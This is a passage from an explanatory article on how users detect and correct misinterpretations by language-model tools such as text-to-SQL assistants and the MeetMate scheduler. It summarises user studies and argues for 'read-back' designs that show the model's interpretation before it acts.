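| A conversation with a chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. With about 140 repairs per method, the study could have missed a real gain of ten points. The researchers also counted a repair as hand editing if the participant ignored the tool provided, which makes the methods harder to compare. The clearest difference was in speed on easy queries, which took 32 seconds by hand and 96 seconds with the chatbot.

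Sixteen of the 26 participants ranked the chatbot last. It often misunderstood their corrections and sometimes introduced new errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in one part of a query, it also changed a column in another part. The chatbot was an older research system, and a current model would follow such an instruction much more reliably. A less dated complaint was that it did not explain its changes, so participants had to check the whole query again after every correction.

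Participants preferred the step-by-step explanations. Most found them useful for locating an error, but half found them no use for repairing one. The menus let people replace a term but not add or remove part of the query, so they could change a wrong column but not delete an invented condition. Participants did best when the error was a single wrong value, repairing 61% of those and 48% of errors in how the query combined tables. A wrong street name in a route planner is also a single value, but an invented ordering rule has to be deleted, which a menu of alternative places wouldn't allow.

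When users can't see how the model interpreted their request, they have to guess what to correct. One MeetMate participant rewrote the same preference in four different ways. Another reworded a request, thinking the first wording might have been at fault. Participants often couldn't tell whether the system had misunderstood them or simply couldn't do what they asked, and rewording helps only in the first case.

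### Whether users notice quiet errors

Every query in Ning and colleagues' study was already wrong, and participants were asked to repair it. The study therefore shows that people who are looking for an error fix it a little over half the time, but not how often people would notice one during their normal work.

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions about databases. Half wrote the queries themselves. The other half typed the questions in English into a commercial tool based on GPT-4o, and could check and edit the SQL it produced. The tool's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few people, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and excluding one session in which the tool kept timing out reduces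 it to 14 points. Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour.

The tool tested each query before displaying it and rejected any that wouldn't run, so the wrong queries that got through nearly always produced a plausible table. This check is useful, but the errors it leaves are the hardest for the user to see.

The researchers also recorded people thinking aloud. Positive remarks during a task didn't reliably predict whether the final answer was right, with or without the tool. This is weak evidence about whether people notice wrong answers, because only four of the ten tool users' recordings were clear enough to analyse. People who accepted a wrong answer may also have had doubts but been unable to find the fault. Still, the participants could read SQL and had hints about which columns to use, so most chatbot users would have less to help them spot a mistake.

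People also missed errors in plain English. Many participants in Zheng and colleagues' study of everyday decisions accepted recommendations that broke their own requirements. Three of the ten MeetMate participants overlooked the one-sentence explanations that came with each suggested time. The participant with the 24-hour limit noticed something odd but found an innocent explanation for it.

Some misreadings are easy to see in the result, such as a missing stop or a meeting on the wrong day. An unnecessary rule added by the model is harder to notice because it may only make the result slightly worse, with a longer route or a less convenient time, and the user has no better result to compare it with.

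### Reading the request back

Before acting on a request, software can show the user how the model has read it. For the errand example, a route planner might display "Supermarket first, then library. No time limit." The user can then see the rule the model invented without having to work out why a route looks odd. She can reply "any order", or delete the rule if the screen allows it.

A read-back doesn't depend on the model having doubts, which makes it suited to misreadings. Its value can be estimated in the same way as that of a question. Let p be the share of requests that the model reads correctly, E the cost of acting on a misreading, k the cost of correcting it beforehand, and d the chance that a user spots the error in the read-back. Reading it back is worthwhile if the effort of reading is less than

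(1 − p) × d × (E − k).

Suppose a model misreads one booking in 20, a wrong booking wastes an hour, a correction takes a minute, and a third of users spot the error. The formula gives an average saving of 0.05 × 1/3 × 59, or about one minute per booking. A short line takes a few seconds to read, so it is worth showing. If the error is a wrong song, which takes a minute to fix afterwards and half a minute beforehand, the saving is only about half a second, and the system should just play the song.

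The weakest number in this estimate is d. Its value of a third is close to the share of people in Zheng and colleagues' study who named the broken requirement, but they were reading whole paragraphs of advice, and a short list of fields should be easier to check. However, people who see a read-back before every action will probably stop reading it.

The wording of the read-back has to come from the fields that the program will use, or it can hide the program's errors. In MeetMate, a language model wrote explanations from a list of the preferences that each suggested time met or missed. The generated programs that checked the preferences also produced this list. The researchers found no explanation that misstated its list, but the list itself can be wrong. If the program for "within 24 hours" has the comparison the wrong way round, it marks a meeting three days away as satisfying the preference,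 and the explanation repeats the error.

When the model turns a request into code, showing what the code does to a few examples may be clearer than describing it. MeetMate could have displayed "Tomorrow at 10 am: too early. Thursday at 10 am: fine." A person who wanted a meeting within 24 hours would see at once that the code had reversed the request. The step-by-step tool in Ning and colleagues' study worked partly by running each part of a query and showing the result. One participant realized a query was faulty when one part returned nothing.

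A tool that shows how it interpreted a request, in a form the user can edit, may also help with repair. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a test of SQLucid, which explains a database query in plain language, highlights how the explanation matches the data, and lets the user edit it directly. The 30 participants completed 85% of their tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% with the step-by-step and chatbot tools that Ning and colleagues also used. This large gain conflicts with the flat results in the earlier study. Query difficulty may partly explain the conflict, since Ning and colleagues deliberately used errors from strong models on complicated databases.

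A read-back could also highlight details the model added. The software could require the model to quote the words that support each field, and highlight any field with weak support. For example, the user's words directly support "back by 7 PM", but only the word "and" supports "supermarket first". This would make checking easier but would not replace it, because a model that has misread a sentence may still produce a convincing quotation.

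Reading back is harder for an agent, which fills in its fields a few at a time over a long task. It could state the goal and the limits before it starts, then read back only actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The opening statement matters most for misreadings of the goal, because everything the agent does afterwards depends on the goal, and a correction at that point leaves no wrong answers in the conversation.
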